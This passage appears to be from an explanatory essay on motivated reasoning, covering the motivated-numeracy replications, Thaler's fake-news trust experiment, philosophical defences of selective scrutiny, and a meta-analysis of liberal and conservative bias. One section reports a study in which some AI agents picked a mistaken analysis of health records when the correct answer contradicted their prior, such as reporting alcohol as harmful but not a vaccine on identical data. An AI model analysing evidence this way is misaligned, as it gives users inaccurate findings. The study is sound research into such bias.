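Numerate partisans were no worse than less numerate ones at reading an unwelcome table, but their skill helped them much less than it did with a welcome one. If we average the two columns, numerate liberal Democrats were still right about 22 points more often than less numerate ones, and numerate conservative Republicans 12 points more often. So even in the original experiment, people who were good with numbers made fewer mistakes about guns. They were "more biased" only in the sense that their mistakes were split more unevenly between welcome and unwelcome tables.

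The study also had few highly numerate participants. If equal numbers of people saw each of the four versions, only about 55 participants from the top tenth in numeracy saw a gun table, and they must be divided further by politics and by which answer was correct. The estimates for highly numerate partisans therefore depend heavily on a statistical model fitted to everyone else.

### Checking the sums only when the answer is unwelcome

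Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people check the numbers when they dislike their first impression. Suppose a liberal Democrat who is good with numbers first thinks the table shows that gun bans raised crime. She works out the percentages and finds that it shows the opposite. If she first thinks the table shows that bans reduced crime, she accepts this without checking and gets the answer wrong when the table actually shows an increase. A Democrat who is bad with numbers may be just as unhappy to think that bans raised crime but be unable to find the mistake in her reading.

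This is again the difference between asking "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?" As in the card-puzzle experiments, an unwelcome first impression seems to lead people to the correct method if they know it. Kahan's co-author Erica Dawson had also worked on those experiments.

The numerate participants were presumably doing some arithmetic rather than ignoring the numbers and picking their party's answer. Kahan and colleagues point out that people with low numeracy could have picked their party's answer just as easily, and would then have been right just as often when the correct answer suited them, but they were right less often. This is an inference from participants' answers, not from any record of how long they spent or what they calculated.

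As in the climate survey, the gap between the two sides did not shrink among people best able to understand the evidence. If Kahan is right, teaching everyone more statistics would not settle the argument about guns, and might even help each side keep arguing more effectively.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 Brown University students nine problems each, on subjects including gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for police. The students were overwhelmingly liberal, so they compared problems where the correct answer suited liberals with problems where it didn't. The researchers dropped some problems that were too easy or that few students cared about, and tested for the numeracy effect in the 55 students who had seen every kind of problem.

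The students did better when the correct answer suited them, and numerate students did better overall. But numeracy did not increase the bias. Among students who simply answered the problems, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 25 points for the more numerate and 26 for the less numerate.

Half the students first saw several written interpretations of the data, one of which used the correct method, and had to pick the best. This raised the more numerate students' overall success rate, on neutral and political problems together, from 43% to 68% and reduced their bias to 3 points. They could evidently recognize the right method even when they disliked the conclusion it supported. The less numerate students' bias also fell, to 11 points, but their overall success rate dropped from 28% to 13%, so they had not become better at reading the data.

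Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect the numeracy effect. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog used their study as an example of how replication can go wrong. Kahan and Peters also argued that the effect should be tested on a large sample of typical Americans. Brown students are not typical, and even the less numerate half of them would probably have counted as good with numbers in Kahan's sample.

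Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, set out to meet this objection. They asked one of the original researchers, who confirmed that the AmeriSpeak panel, which is designed to represent the US population, would be good enough. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,355 people in January 2022. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers Kahan had used. None of them saw a skin-cream table, so about four times as many people read a political table as in the original experiment.

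People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also right more often, and the same rise in numeracy went with nearly the same increase in the chance of a correct answer, 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and 11.0 when it was unwelcome. Under Kahan's explanation, the second figure should be much smaller.

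Taken alone, the gun control results leaned in the opposite direction from Kahan's. People in the less numerate half were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points in the more numerate half, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .089). Of the five topics, only taxation showed results leaning towards Kahan's pattern, and that could also be due to chance (p = .069). Some of the article's confidence intervals must be misprints, since one does not contain its estimate, but the main estimates and p-values all support the same conclusion.

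Stagnaro and colleagues also counted other researchers' earlier attempts to reproduce the numeracy effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the failed studies may have been too small to detect the effect.

Researchers classify a preregistered 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues differently, which shows how much the count depends on judgement. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, say the replication found no evidence for the pattern, while Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the mixed results.

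More recent work has also failed to show clearly that numeracy makes bias worse. In an experiment reported in *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), people judged two invented studies and favoured the one that fitted their attitude. More numerate people were better at identifying what each study had found. Numeracy did not significantly change how far people favoured their own side, though the data were inconclusive about whether it had any effect.

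The finding that partisans misread data in their own favour has therefore held up. The size of the bias is less certain, because Stagnaro's 9 points is far below Kahan's 25 and 45, which describe people with fairly clear political views. The finding that skill with numbers increases the bias was not replicated in the largest test, which followed the original researchers' advice about whom to recruit. It might still hold for a particular issue or at a particular time, since the two experiments were nine years and several elections apart, but there is no longer good reason to expect it in general. Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable students were more biased is separate, because someone can follow politics closely and still be bad with percentages.

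### Whether able people expect different answers

Even if the numeracy effect had replicated, it would not have shown that numerate people were protecting their political identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object that such experiments often fail to separate political identity from existing beliefs about the facts. Kahan could randomly assign the tables, but not people's numeracy or their earlier reading about guns.

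Suppose two Democrats glance at a table that seems to show that gun bans increase crime. Both assume that a first glance at a study is three times as likely to point the right way as the wrong way. One is good with numbers, has read a lot about guns and starts out 90% sure that bans reduce crime (odds of 9 to 1). The glance lowers her confidence to 75% (3 to 1). She still thinks she has probably misread the table, so she checks it. The other starts out 60% sure (1.5 to 1), drops to 33% (1 to 2) and sees little reason to check. The numerate Democrat will look more biased, although neither cares which answer is true.

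One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations matter. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that bans increased crime than when it showed that they reduced it. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, this shared expectation affected answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

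Numerate people might also rely more on their existing beliefs, even if those beliefs are no stronger than anyone else's. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by asking people what they believed about the facts in question. People were 6 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief, but this effect was no larger among numerate people than among others.

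After Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account, people were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. This is some evidence that partisans both expect and want certain answers. It is not conclusive, because a survey question measures beliefs only roughly. People who answer that gun control "probably" reduces deaths may be anywhere from mildly inclined to think so to nearly certain, and their politics may help predict how sure they are.

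In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), the philosophers Glüer and Spectre reconstruct how Kahan's effect is supposed to come about. They call the science on whether such effects exist "hardly settled at present".

The wider debate is about analytic thinking, meaning a readiness to question one's first answer. Psychologists often measure it with the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Kahan reported in 2013 that people who did well on this test were more inclined than others to accept or reject evidence according to their politics. The objection about prior beliefs applies here too, because people who like to think things through may already have considered the issue and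 formed firmer views.

McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook studied a range of scientific issues that people generally assume are politically divisive. They found very little disagreement between partisans on most of them, and people who reasoned better were broadly more likely to accept the scientific view. Much of this fits Kahan's view that very few factual questions ever become badges of group loyalty. He gives antibiotics and mobile phone radiation as examples of subjects that do not divide Americans. On such subjects, he too expects people who are good at reasoning to use that skill to get closer to the truth.

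## The trust-in-news experiment and whether harsher scrutiny is irrational

Two people can give a study the same low rating, one because she dislikes its result and the other because she has good reason to expect the opposite. These reasons have been hard to separate in nearly every experiment on political arguments, because partisans tend to believe what they want to be true.

Researchers can try to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and some did so without knowing its result. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased ratings. But people's support for a policy may influence whether they think it works, and vice versa, so asking two questions may not fully separate beliefs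 from wishes.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler gave people messages that should not have affected their trust in the source unless they wanted a particular answer.

### How the experiment removes prior beliefs

Participants answered factual questions with a median guess, a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. In one question, they read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016.

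A computer then chose at random between True News, which was always right, and Fake News, which was always wrong. Without naming the source, it told the participant that the answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. She rated the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the murder rate to be higher and Democrats would want it to be lower.

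It matters that the message refers to the participant's own guess. Suppose it had said instead that the murder rate rose under Obama. A Republican who was 80% sure of this would expect True News to say so with probability 0.8 and Fake News with probability 0.2. If she started out thinking the two sources were equally likely, she should now be 80% sure that the message came from True News, compared with only 20% if it had said that the rate fell. Her trust in the two messages would differ by 60 points even if she didn't care what the answer was.

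A median guess removes this difference. Call the true answer θ, her guess μ and the message "greater than your guess" G. Since she thinks the answer is equally likely to be on either side of her guess:

P(G|True News) = P(θ > μ) = 1/2

P(G|Fake News) = P(θ < μ) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds that the source is True News don't change. The same is true if the message says "less than". A strong opinion makes no difference, because someone who is sure that murder rose sharply will make a high guess, and the message will compare the answer with that guess. People who generally change their minds too little, or rely too much on their prior beliefs, should also trust both messages equally.

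Thaler describes a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if she had received an extra piece of evidence:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + φ × (appeal of the message being true − appeal of it being false)

If φ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule. If it is above zero, she trusts a message more when she would like it to be true. Accurate answers improved participants' chance of winning a $10 bonus, and the scoring rewarded them for reporting their real median and level of trust.

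### A nine-point difference in trust

Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans, and most of the analysis uses these 897. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination.

On average, participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it suited their party (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. It ranged from an estimated 4 points among people who rated the two parties equally to about 14 among those who rated them as far apart as possible. People were also more inclined to trust messages saying they had done better in the experiment than they had guessed.

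The experiment included three neutral questions for comparison, on subjects such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more than neutral ones, and unwelcome messages about 5 points less. They therefore seem to have trusted good news too much and bad news too little.

A bias of nine points is modest for a single message. Average trust in the political messages was 57%, so by a rough calculation people treated a welcome message as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of True News, and an unwelcome one as if the ratio were 1/1.2. But if this happened with ten welcome messages in a row from one source, someone who started at even odds would end up about 86% sure the source was reliable.

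Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points, though not on the neutral topics. People who want the murder rate to be low tend to guess too low, so True News tells them that the answer is higher than their guess, while Fake News tells them that it is even lower.

About half the participants could guess again after reading the message. They were more likely to follow it when it suited their party, but this difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted the message. The bias therefore seems to have affected their judgement of the source rather than how they used that judgement to revise their guess. This fits a proposal by Sommer and others, reported by Hutmacher and colleagues, that wishes can influence how people choose and evaluate evidence but not the final step of changing a belief.

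Participants spent about as long on unwelcome messages (14.8 seconds on average) as on welcome ones (14.6 seconds). Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students had spent several seconds longer on opposing arguments, but those arguments contained claims the students could dispute, whereas Thaler's messages were one sentence long. Thaler's experiment is good evidence that wishes affect trust, but it doesn't show that they make people search harder for flaws.

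### Other explanations for the result

The calculation assumes that people gave their median guess. Some may have given an average instead, which would matter if they thought very high answers were more plausible than very low ones, or the reverse. Thaler also asked participants for a range around each guess, and the results were similar in the 32% of cases where the guess was exactly in the middle of the range.

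Participants may also have misunderstood "Fake News". If they thought it told the truth at random, they should still have trusted welcome and unwelcome messages equally. If they thought it was biased against their party, they would have had reason to distrust unwelcome messages. But they should also have learned more from welcome messages than from unwelcome ones that they trusted equally, and Thaler found no clear sign of this. He acknowledges that his data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants believed this.

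The hardest explanation to rule out is that people answered too quickly at first. A Democrat might guess 54, read the message, think longer and decide that the rate was probably lower. She would then have a good reason to trust a message saying "less than 54". Thaler replies that people did not spend more time thinking about good news, but this does not fully answer the objection, because she could have had the same second thoughts after either message.

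A preregistered replication with new participants a year later confirmed the main results, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the replication used the same basic design, so any misunderstanding that affected the first experiment could have affected the second.

### When it pays to look harder for flaws

Thaler's participants had no good reason to trust one message more than the other. Readers of real arguments often do have such a reason, and Edwards and Smith used it to defend the bias they had found. Their defence, which they credit to the philosopher Patrick Maher, treats reading an argument as a choice about how to spend effort:

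1. A reader can accept an argument more or less at face value or search it for a flaw.
2. She gains by judging the argument correctly and loses by misjudging it, and searching takes effort.
3. It is therefore worth searching only if the argument is likely enough to contain a flaw.
4. Arguments for improbable conclusions are more likely to contain flaws.
5. If an argument conflicts with what she believes, its conclusion will seem improbable to her.

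So she should search incongruent arguments for flaws more often. For example, suppose half of all arguments for true conclusions are flawed, and all arguments for false conclusions are. If an argument has a flaw, a search finds it half the time. She gains 10 points for finding a flaw and loses 4 points for each search.

| | Conclusion she thinks 90% likely | Conclusion she thinks 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
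| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Expected gain from searching | 0.55 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.75 | 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75 |
| Cost of searching | 4 | 4 |

Only the second search is worth the effort. Edwards and Smith compare this to how scientists work. A psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will spend a long time finding out what went wrong, but if the effect appears, she will move on to the next study.

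The conclusion depends on how much is at stake. Both searches would be worthwhile if finding a flaw were worth 20 points, and neither would be if it were worth 8. The defence therefore works best for moderately important questions. Someone voting on whether to abolish the death penalty may have good reason to check the arguments on both sides.

Whether harsher scrutiny is rational also depends on where the reader's beliefs came from. Edwards and Smith accept that she is fully rational only if she reached those beliefs by sound reasoning, and they doubt that people always do this on subjects such as abortion and gay rights. If she is 90% sure of something only because her friends are, she will search the wrong arguments for flaws.

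Even if her beliefs are sound, the defence justifies leaving a congruent argument unchecked, but not assuming that it is good. In the example, the argument she doesn't check still has a 55% chance of being flawed. Finding no flaw in an argument is also evidence for its conclusion, because a search will find none in 75% of arguments for true conclusions and 50% of arguments for false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she looks for a flaw in the argument she disbelieves and finds none, her confidence in its conclusion should rise from 10% to about 14%.

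People's wishes can also give them a reason to search for flaws, because wishes affect what is at stake. A heavy coffee drinker who wrongly accepts that caffeine is dangerous will give up something she enjoys, while a woman who never drinks coffee loses nothing by the same mistake. So it is reasonable for the coffee drinker to check a study of caffeine's dangers more carefully. But her love of coffee doesn't make the study more likely to be flawed, so it can't justify rating the same evidence lower once she has checked it.

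### Using the same belief twice

Spending more effort on an argument is different from giving it less weight. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a claim is true (odds of 1 to 9). She reads an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 4 and an argument against it with a ratio of 1/4. These should cancel out:

1/9 × 4 × 1/4 = 1/9

She should still think the chance is 10%. But suppose she dismisses the argument for the claim because its conclusion is so improbable, and accepts the argument against it. Her odds become 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, a probability of about 2.7%. She has used her doubt twice, first as her starting point and again as a reason to ignore the argument. After five such pairs of arguments, she would think the chance was about 1 in 9,000, although the evidence was balanced.

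She can still use her doubts about the claim to judge its source. Suppose she thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true and the source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one is right half the time. If the source says the claim is true, she should lower the chance that it is reliable to 17%, because an unreliable source is more likely to say something so improbable. But she should also raise her confidence in the claim from 10% to 25%.

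It would be a mistake for her to use her lowered trust in the source, 17%, to work out how much its statement should affect her belief in the claim. She would get a likelihood ratio of 1.4 instead of 3 and end up about 13% confident in the claim. A low rating of a source or a study can therefore be reasonable, and people who give one while becoming more confident in the conclusion, as Guess and Coppock's participants did, may not be making a mistake.

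### Kelly on finding real flaws

Several philosophers and psychologists have defended the stronger claim that reasonable people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) begins with a bad reason for moving apart, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If executions deter murder, then any evidence that they don't is misleading, so someone who believes in deterrence might conclude that he can ignore all such evidence.

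Kelly thinks this is clearly unreasonable. He gives the philosopher Gilbert Harman's answer to the puzzle, which is that new evidence against deterrence may leave the person without enough reason to believe in it, and so without a reason to call the evidence misleading. Kelly adds that someone who reasoned this way would let chance decide his opinions. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, he would believe whichever he met first and ignore the other.

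But participants in the experiments tend to pay more attention to opposing evidence than to supporting evidence. Kelly points out that people who look harder for flaws are more likely to find real ones. For example, a reader who disbelieves an argument's conclusion might notice that a word subtly changes meaning halfway through. She might have missed this if she had agreed with the conclusion, but the flaw is still there, and it would be odd to ask her to forget it. On Kelly's view, she can be justified in growing more confident in her original belief, because she is responding to the evidence she now has.

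This is convincing for each flaw taken separately but less so for the evidence as a whole. Suppose each side has ten arguments, five of them flawed. She examines only her opponents' arguments and finds all five flawed ones, which leaves ten apparently good arguments on her side and five on the other. Her objections are all correct, but the two sides are equally strong. How she searched is part of her evidence, so if she remembers that she didn't check her own side, she should expect to find flaws there too.

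Using effort sensibly is also different from ending up with beliefs that fit the evidence. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the view that unequal scrutiny is rational in the practical sense. Even if this is right, someone who saved time by not checking her own side's arguments should be less confident in them. McWilliams's *Evidentialism and belief polarization* (2021) examines whether Kelly's account leaves polarized beliefs justified.

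### Jern and colleagues on background beliefs

Kelly's readers polarize because they look for different flaws. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people may also polarize because they begin with different background assumptions. For example, Smith and Jones leave an unfinished game of chess in a staff room. Alice and Bob walk past and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks that Smith is playing White, so she concludes that he is the better player. Bob thinks that Smith is playing Black, so he reasons just as correctly that Jones is better.

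Jern and colleagues use diagrams of causes and effects to work out when two people can rationally move their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If they agree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence, such as who is playing White in a chess game, and they have different beliefs about it. The same structure also allows their beliefs to move closer together, so if convergence can be rational, divergence can be too.

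They apply this to the 1979 death penalty study by assuming that researchers tend to report results that match their own beliefs, and that participants think most researchers disagree with them. For example, suppose researchers who doubt deterrence report finding it 40% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Researchers who believe in it report finding it 90% of the time if it exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't.

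A supporter of the death penalty who thinks the researchers doubt deterrence will treat a study that finds deterrence as strong evidence for it (a likelihood ratio of 4) and a study that doesn't as weak evidence against it (a ratio of 2/3). After reading one of each, his confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 91%. An opponent who thinks the researchers believe in deterrence gives the two studies ratios of 1.5 and 1/4, and his confidence falls from 20% to 9%.

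This shows that a rational explanation is possible, but Lord and colleagues did not ask the students what they thought researchers believed. Kahan and his collaborators found that, on other subjects, people tend to think scientists agree with them. If the death penalty supporter thought researchers agreed with him, his confidence would fall from 80% to 60% in the same calculation, and the two sides would move closer together. Jern and colleagues offer another explanation of Lord's study, and in their own experiment people's beliefs tended to move in the directions the theory predicts.

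According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two ideally rational people can polarize even with an endless supply of shared evidence. This shows that rational polarization is possible, but not how often people actually polarize for good reasons.

### Dorst on predictable polarization

Alice cannot know whether the chessboard will make her think better of Smith until she looks at it. But people can sometimes predict how their opinions will change. A student who chooses a politically one-sided university may expect to leave with views closer to those of her classmates.

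Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, this kind of predictable polarization must be irrational, whatever people's background beliefs, because a Bayesian's current confidence equals the average confidence she expects to have after seeing the evidence. If she is at 50% and knows that a test will move her to either 80% or 20%, she must consider the two outcomes equally likely. If she expected to end up at 60% on average, she should already be at 60%. Jern and colleagues' explanation therefore works only if people don't know in advance how the evidence will affect them.

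Dorst proposes dropping one of the standard assumptions, that rational people are always sure what their evidence supports. He argues that people are often unsure in this way when they search their minds for something. For example, someone trying to complete a word with missing letters knows the answer as soon as she sees it. If she doesn't find one, she may be unsure whether no such word exists or she just hasn't thought of it.

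The same applies to looking for flaws. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an argument is flawed, and would spot a flaw half the time if there was one. She will find a flaw in 25% of cases and then be certain the argument is flawed. In the other 75%, her estimate of the chance of a flaw should fall to 33%, so that the average stays at 50%. But if she is unsure how good she is at finding flaws, she may lower it only to 45%. Her average estimate will then be about 59%. She can predict that searching will make her think less of the argument, and if she searches only the arguments against her view, she can predict that she will become more confident in that view.

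Dorst supports this with an experiment and with computer simulations in which the process produces confirmation bias. His account helps explain why people find it hard to notice what they are doing, since each step seems reasonable. But someone who can see the overall drift may not be rational to accept it. She could instead search both sides equally or deliberately give more weight to a search that finds nothing.

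All these accounts were developed partly to explain polarization after mixed evidence, which happens less often than their proponents thought. Kelly called it "empirically well-confirmed", but later experiments that compared people who had read different evidence mostly did not find it. The arguments are more useful for deciding whether people are reasonable to rate opposing evidence harshly, as they do all the time.

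### Two standards of rationality

Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish two views of what unbiased readers should do. On the first, readers may be more critical of evidence that conflicts with what they have good reason to believe. On the second, they should judge a study's quality regardless of its result. Experiments can show which view people follow, but they can't establish which is right.

The two views conflict less if readers distinguish whether a study had a suitable comparison group from how likely it is to contain an unnoticed mistake. What the study found has no bearing on the first question but may well affect the answer to the second. A reader asked only how "convincing" a study is could reasonably answer either question, and most of the experiments on political arguments used ratings of this sort.

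Researchers also often lack a correct answer to compare people's judgements with. Hutmacher and colleagues observe, for example, that there is no right number of strengths and weaknesses to list for an argument. They leave open whether wishes mainly make people think longer about unwelcome evidence or make them apply different standards to it. People might, for instance, compare a politician they like with other politicians and one they dislike with an ideal.

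Some researchers think accuracy is the wrong test, because a biased belief can be useful. An athlete who overestimates her ability may train harder. But such a belief can still be false, and a belief that helps one person may make it harder for a society to agree about evidence.

### Looking for motivated reasoning in AI agents

How a person arrives at a judgement is hard to observe, but researchers can record much of what an AI agent does and run it repeatedly on the same data. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) uses these records and repeated runs to test whether agents analyse the same numbers differently depending on what the numbers are supposed to describe.

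Yang tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were the same each time, but Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". When asked beforehand, all four agents had ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of this cancer and vaccination as the least likely.

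A correct analysis had to adjust for differences between patients before the exposure. The records also included later doctor's visits and medication, which the exposure could have affected, so adjusting for these gave the wrong answer. In one set of records the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for the later visits and medication hid some of the harm. Three of the four agents consistently reported that alcohol was harmful but usually did not report that the vaccine was. GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs.

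An agent might have had a scientific reason for analysing vaccines differently. To check this, Yang made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. An agent that treated later visits as more important for vaccines should adjust for them in both sets, while an agent biased towards results that matched its prior should make the mistake for vaccines in the first set and for alcohol in the second. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer.

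| | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM showed the full reversal, though Gemini rarely made the mistake. Claude's choices changed greatly in the first set but not in the second. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the mistaken analysis, and Yang found that it often followed a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results.

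The agents also ran more commands after finding the correct analysis when it contradicted their prior. With the harmful exposure, Claude ran 4.5 more commands on average for the vaccine and 1.1 more for alcohol. With the harmless exposure, three of the four agents ran more for alcohol, but Claude's difference was only 0.13 commands. Extra checking is weak evidence of bias because, by Edwards and Smith's reasoning, a surprising result justifies it. Choosing a method because of the answer it gives is harder to defend, because the agent then uses its prior to decide what the data show.

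Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive". He defines motivated reasoning as handling evidence selectively in favour of a conclusion that the agent's prior supports, which is closer to what psychologists call disconfirmation bias. He measured what the agents considered likely, but not whether they had anything like a wish. Edwards and Smith's experiment has the same limitation, though Yang's records in much more detail how each judgement came about.

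## Whether both sides do it: liberals, conservatives and scientists

Democrats tend to think the average Republican is more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans think the opposite. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) found this in a survey of 951 visitors to a research website, reported in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*. They also pooled other researchers' experiments to see which party was right, and found that liberals and conservatives favoured welcome information to almost the same degree.

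### Fifty-one experiments with matched information

Their search found more than 1,500 articles, book chapters and dissertations. To qualify, a study had to use American participants and record where they stood on the left-right spectrum. The researchers also had to vary whether information suited the participants' politics, and have them evaluate it.

The information had to be matched, meaning as close to identical as possible except for which side it favoured. The 1979 death penalty study qualified because it paired the same research methods with opposite results. So did a 2003 experiment by Cohen, in which Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy more favourably when they read that their own party in Congress supported it. Taber and Lodge's experiments did not qualify because the arguments on the two sides differed in content.

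Ditto and colleagues also left out studies that only asked for people's general attitudes after reading, because those attitudes depend on people's earlier attitudes as well as on how they judged the information.

Ditto and colleagues were left with 51 studies and 18,815 participants. Most of the original researchers had wanted to show that partisan bias exists and had not reported separate results for liberals and conservatives, so Ditto's team had to ask them for the data. This makes it less likely that the researchers had held back results that made one side look bad.

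Ditto and colleagues expressed the bias in each study as a correlation. The correlation is 0 if people rate the information the same whichever side it favours, and it is higher the more their ratings depend on which side it favours.

| | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |

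Within the same study, conservatives' measured bias was on average 0.009 higher than liberals', with an interval from −0.020 to 0.038.

A correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. Suppose equal numbers of people read a welcome and an unwelcome version of the same study and rate it out of 100, and that ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The welcome version would score about 10 points higher on average. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the welcome version would give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody was biased. The figure would be 63% for liberals and 65% for conservatives. A bias of this size is easy to detect in a large experiment but hard to spot in one person, whose rating also depends on many other things.

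The true average may be smaller. The average correlation was 0.266 in published studies and 0.139 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies with striking results were easier to publish. Two other checks showed no sign of this, however, and the comparison between liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly between published and unpublished studies.

These experiments measured ratings, so they don't show whether anyone searched harder for flaws. Most of them also can't separate rating unwelcome information too harshly from rating welcome information too favorably. Liberals and conservatives could therefore have the same overall bias but different mixes of these two tendencies, and Ditto and his co-authors later suggested studying each tendency separately.

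### Why one study can seem to settle it

Individual studies vary a lot around the averages. Three of the qualifying studies were about gun control: the handgun version of Kahan and Peters's table of numbers, a survey experiment by MacCoun and Paletz, and an unpublished study by Liu. The correlations below come from Ditto and colleagues' list.

| | Participants | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
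| Kahan and Peters | 397 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| MacCoun and Paletz | 156 | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| Liu | 537 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

On its own, the first study suggests that conservatives are biased about guns and liberals hardly are. In the second, liberals favoured their own side, and conservatives gave better ratings to evidence they disagreed with. In the third, both sides were clearly biased. Ditto and colleagues estimate that in most studies of this kind, the true difference between the sides would fall between about 0.175 in one direction and 0.175 in the other. They tested whether the topic, the type of participants or the type of information explained the variation, and found no significant differences, though some of the groups they compared contained only three or four studies.

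The overall result puzzled some psychologists because conservatives score higher, on average, on measures of wanting order and certainty, which might be expected to make them resist unwelcome evidence more. Ditto and colleagues suggest that these traits may affect which subjects people are defensive about, or what they choose to read, rather than how they judge evidence once they see it.

Guay and Johnston investigated the puzzle directly in a 2022 article. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments and reanalyse the data in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In the first experiment, people read a table with the same counts as the skin-cream problem, but about issues including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. In the second, they judged features of a study, such as whether its sample was large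 enough. Participants favoured their own side in both experiments. Guay and Johnston found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", and no sign that people with a stronger need for certainty were more biased.

Briggs and colleagues checked whether this result might be misleading. If one party had been worse at arithmetic, its members' honest mistakes could have hidden a difference in bias, but Democrats and Republicans scored almost the same on a short maths test (42% and 43% correct). The result also changed little when the researchers removed people whose ideology did not match their party, or when they changed the statistical adjustments.

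They also tested three traits or sets of values one at a time, including openness to experience, across nine versions of the analysis. Two of these 27 tests were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and we would expect one or two by chance. The reanalysis used the original data, so it shows that the finding did not depend on how Guay and Johnston analysed their results, but it can't show that new participants would behave the same way.

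### Baron and Jost's objection

In *False Equivalence* (2018), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost argue that the meta-analysis created a false equivalence. They object first to the choice of topics. The researchers who ran the original studies were not trying to compare left and right, and Baron and Jost think their choices of issue and method made differences unlikely to appear. A researcher who wants to demonstrate bias in general will probably pick a subject such as the death penalty, on which both sides have strong opinions, and has no reason to pick one on which only one side is stubborn.

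Ditto and the same co-authors reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the studies covered many of the main American controversies, from abortion to immigration and taxes. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of all political disagreements. Equally strong preferences also don't guarantee equal bias, since Democrats might judge a policy by its contents and Republicans by their party's position. The reply is convincing about well-known controversies, but the meta-analysis provides less evidence about subjects on which only one side cares about the answer.

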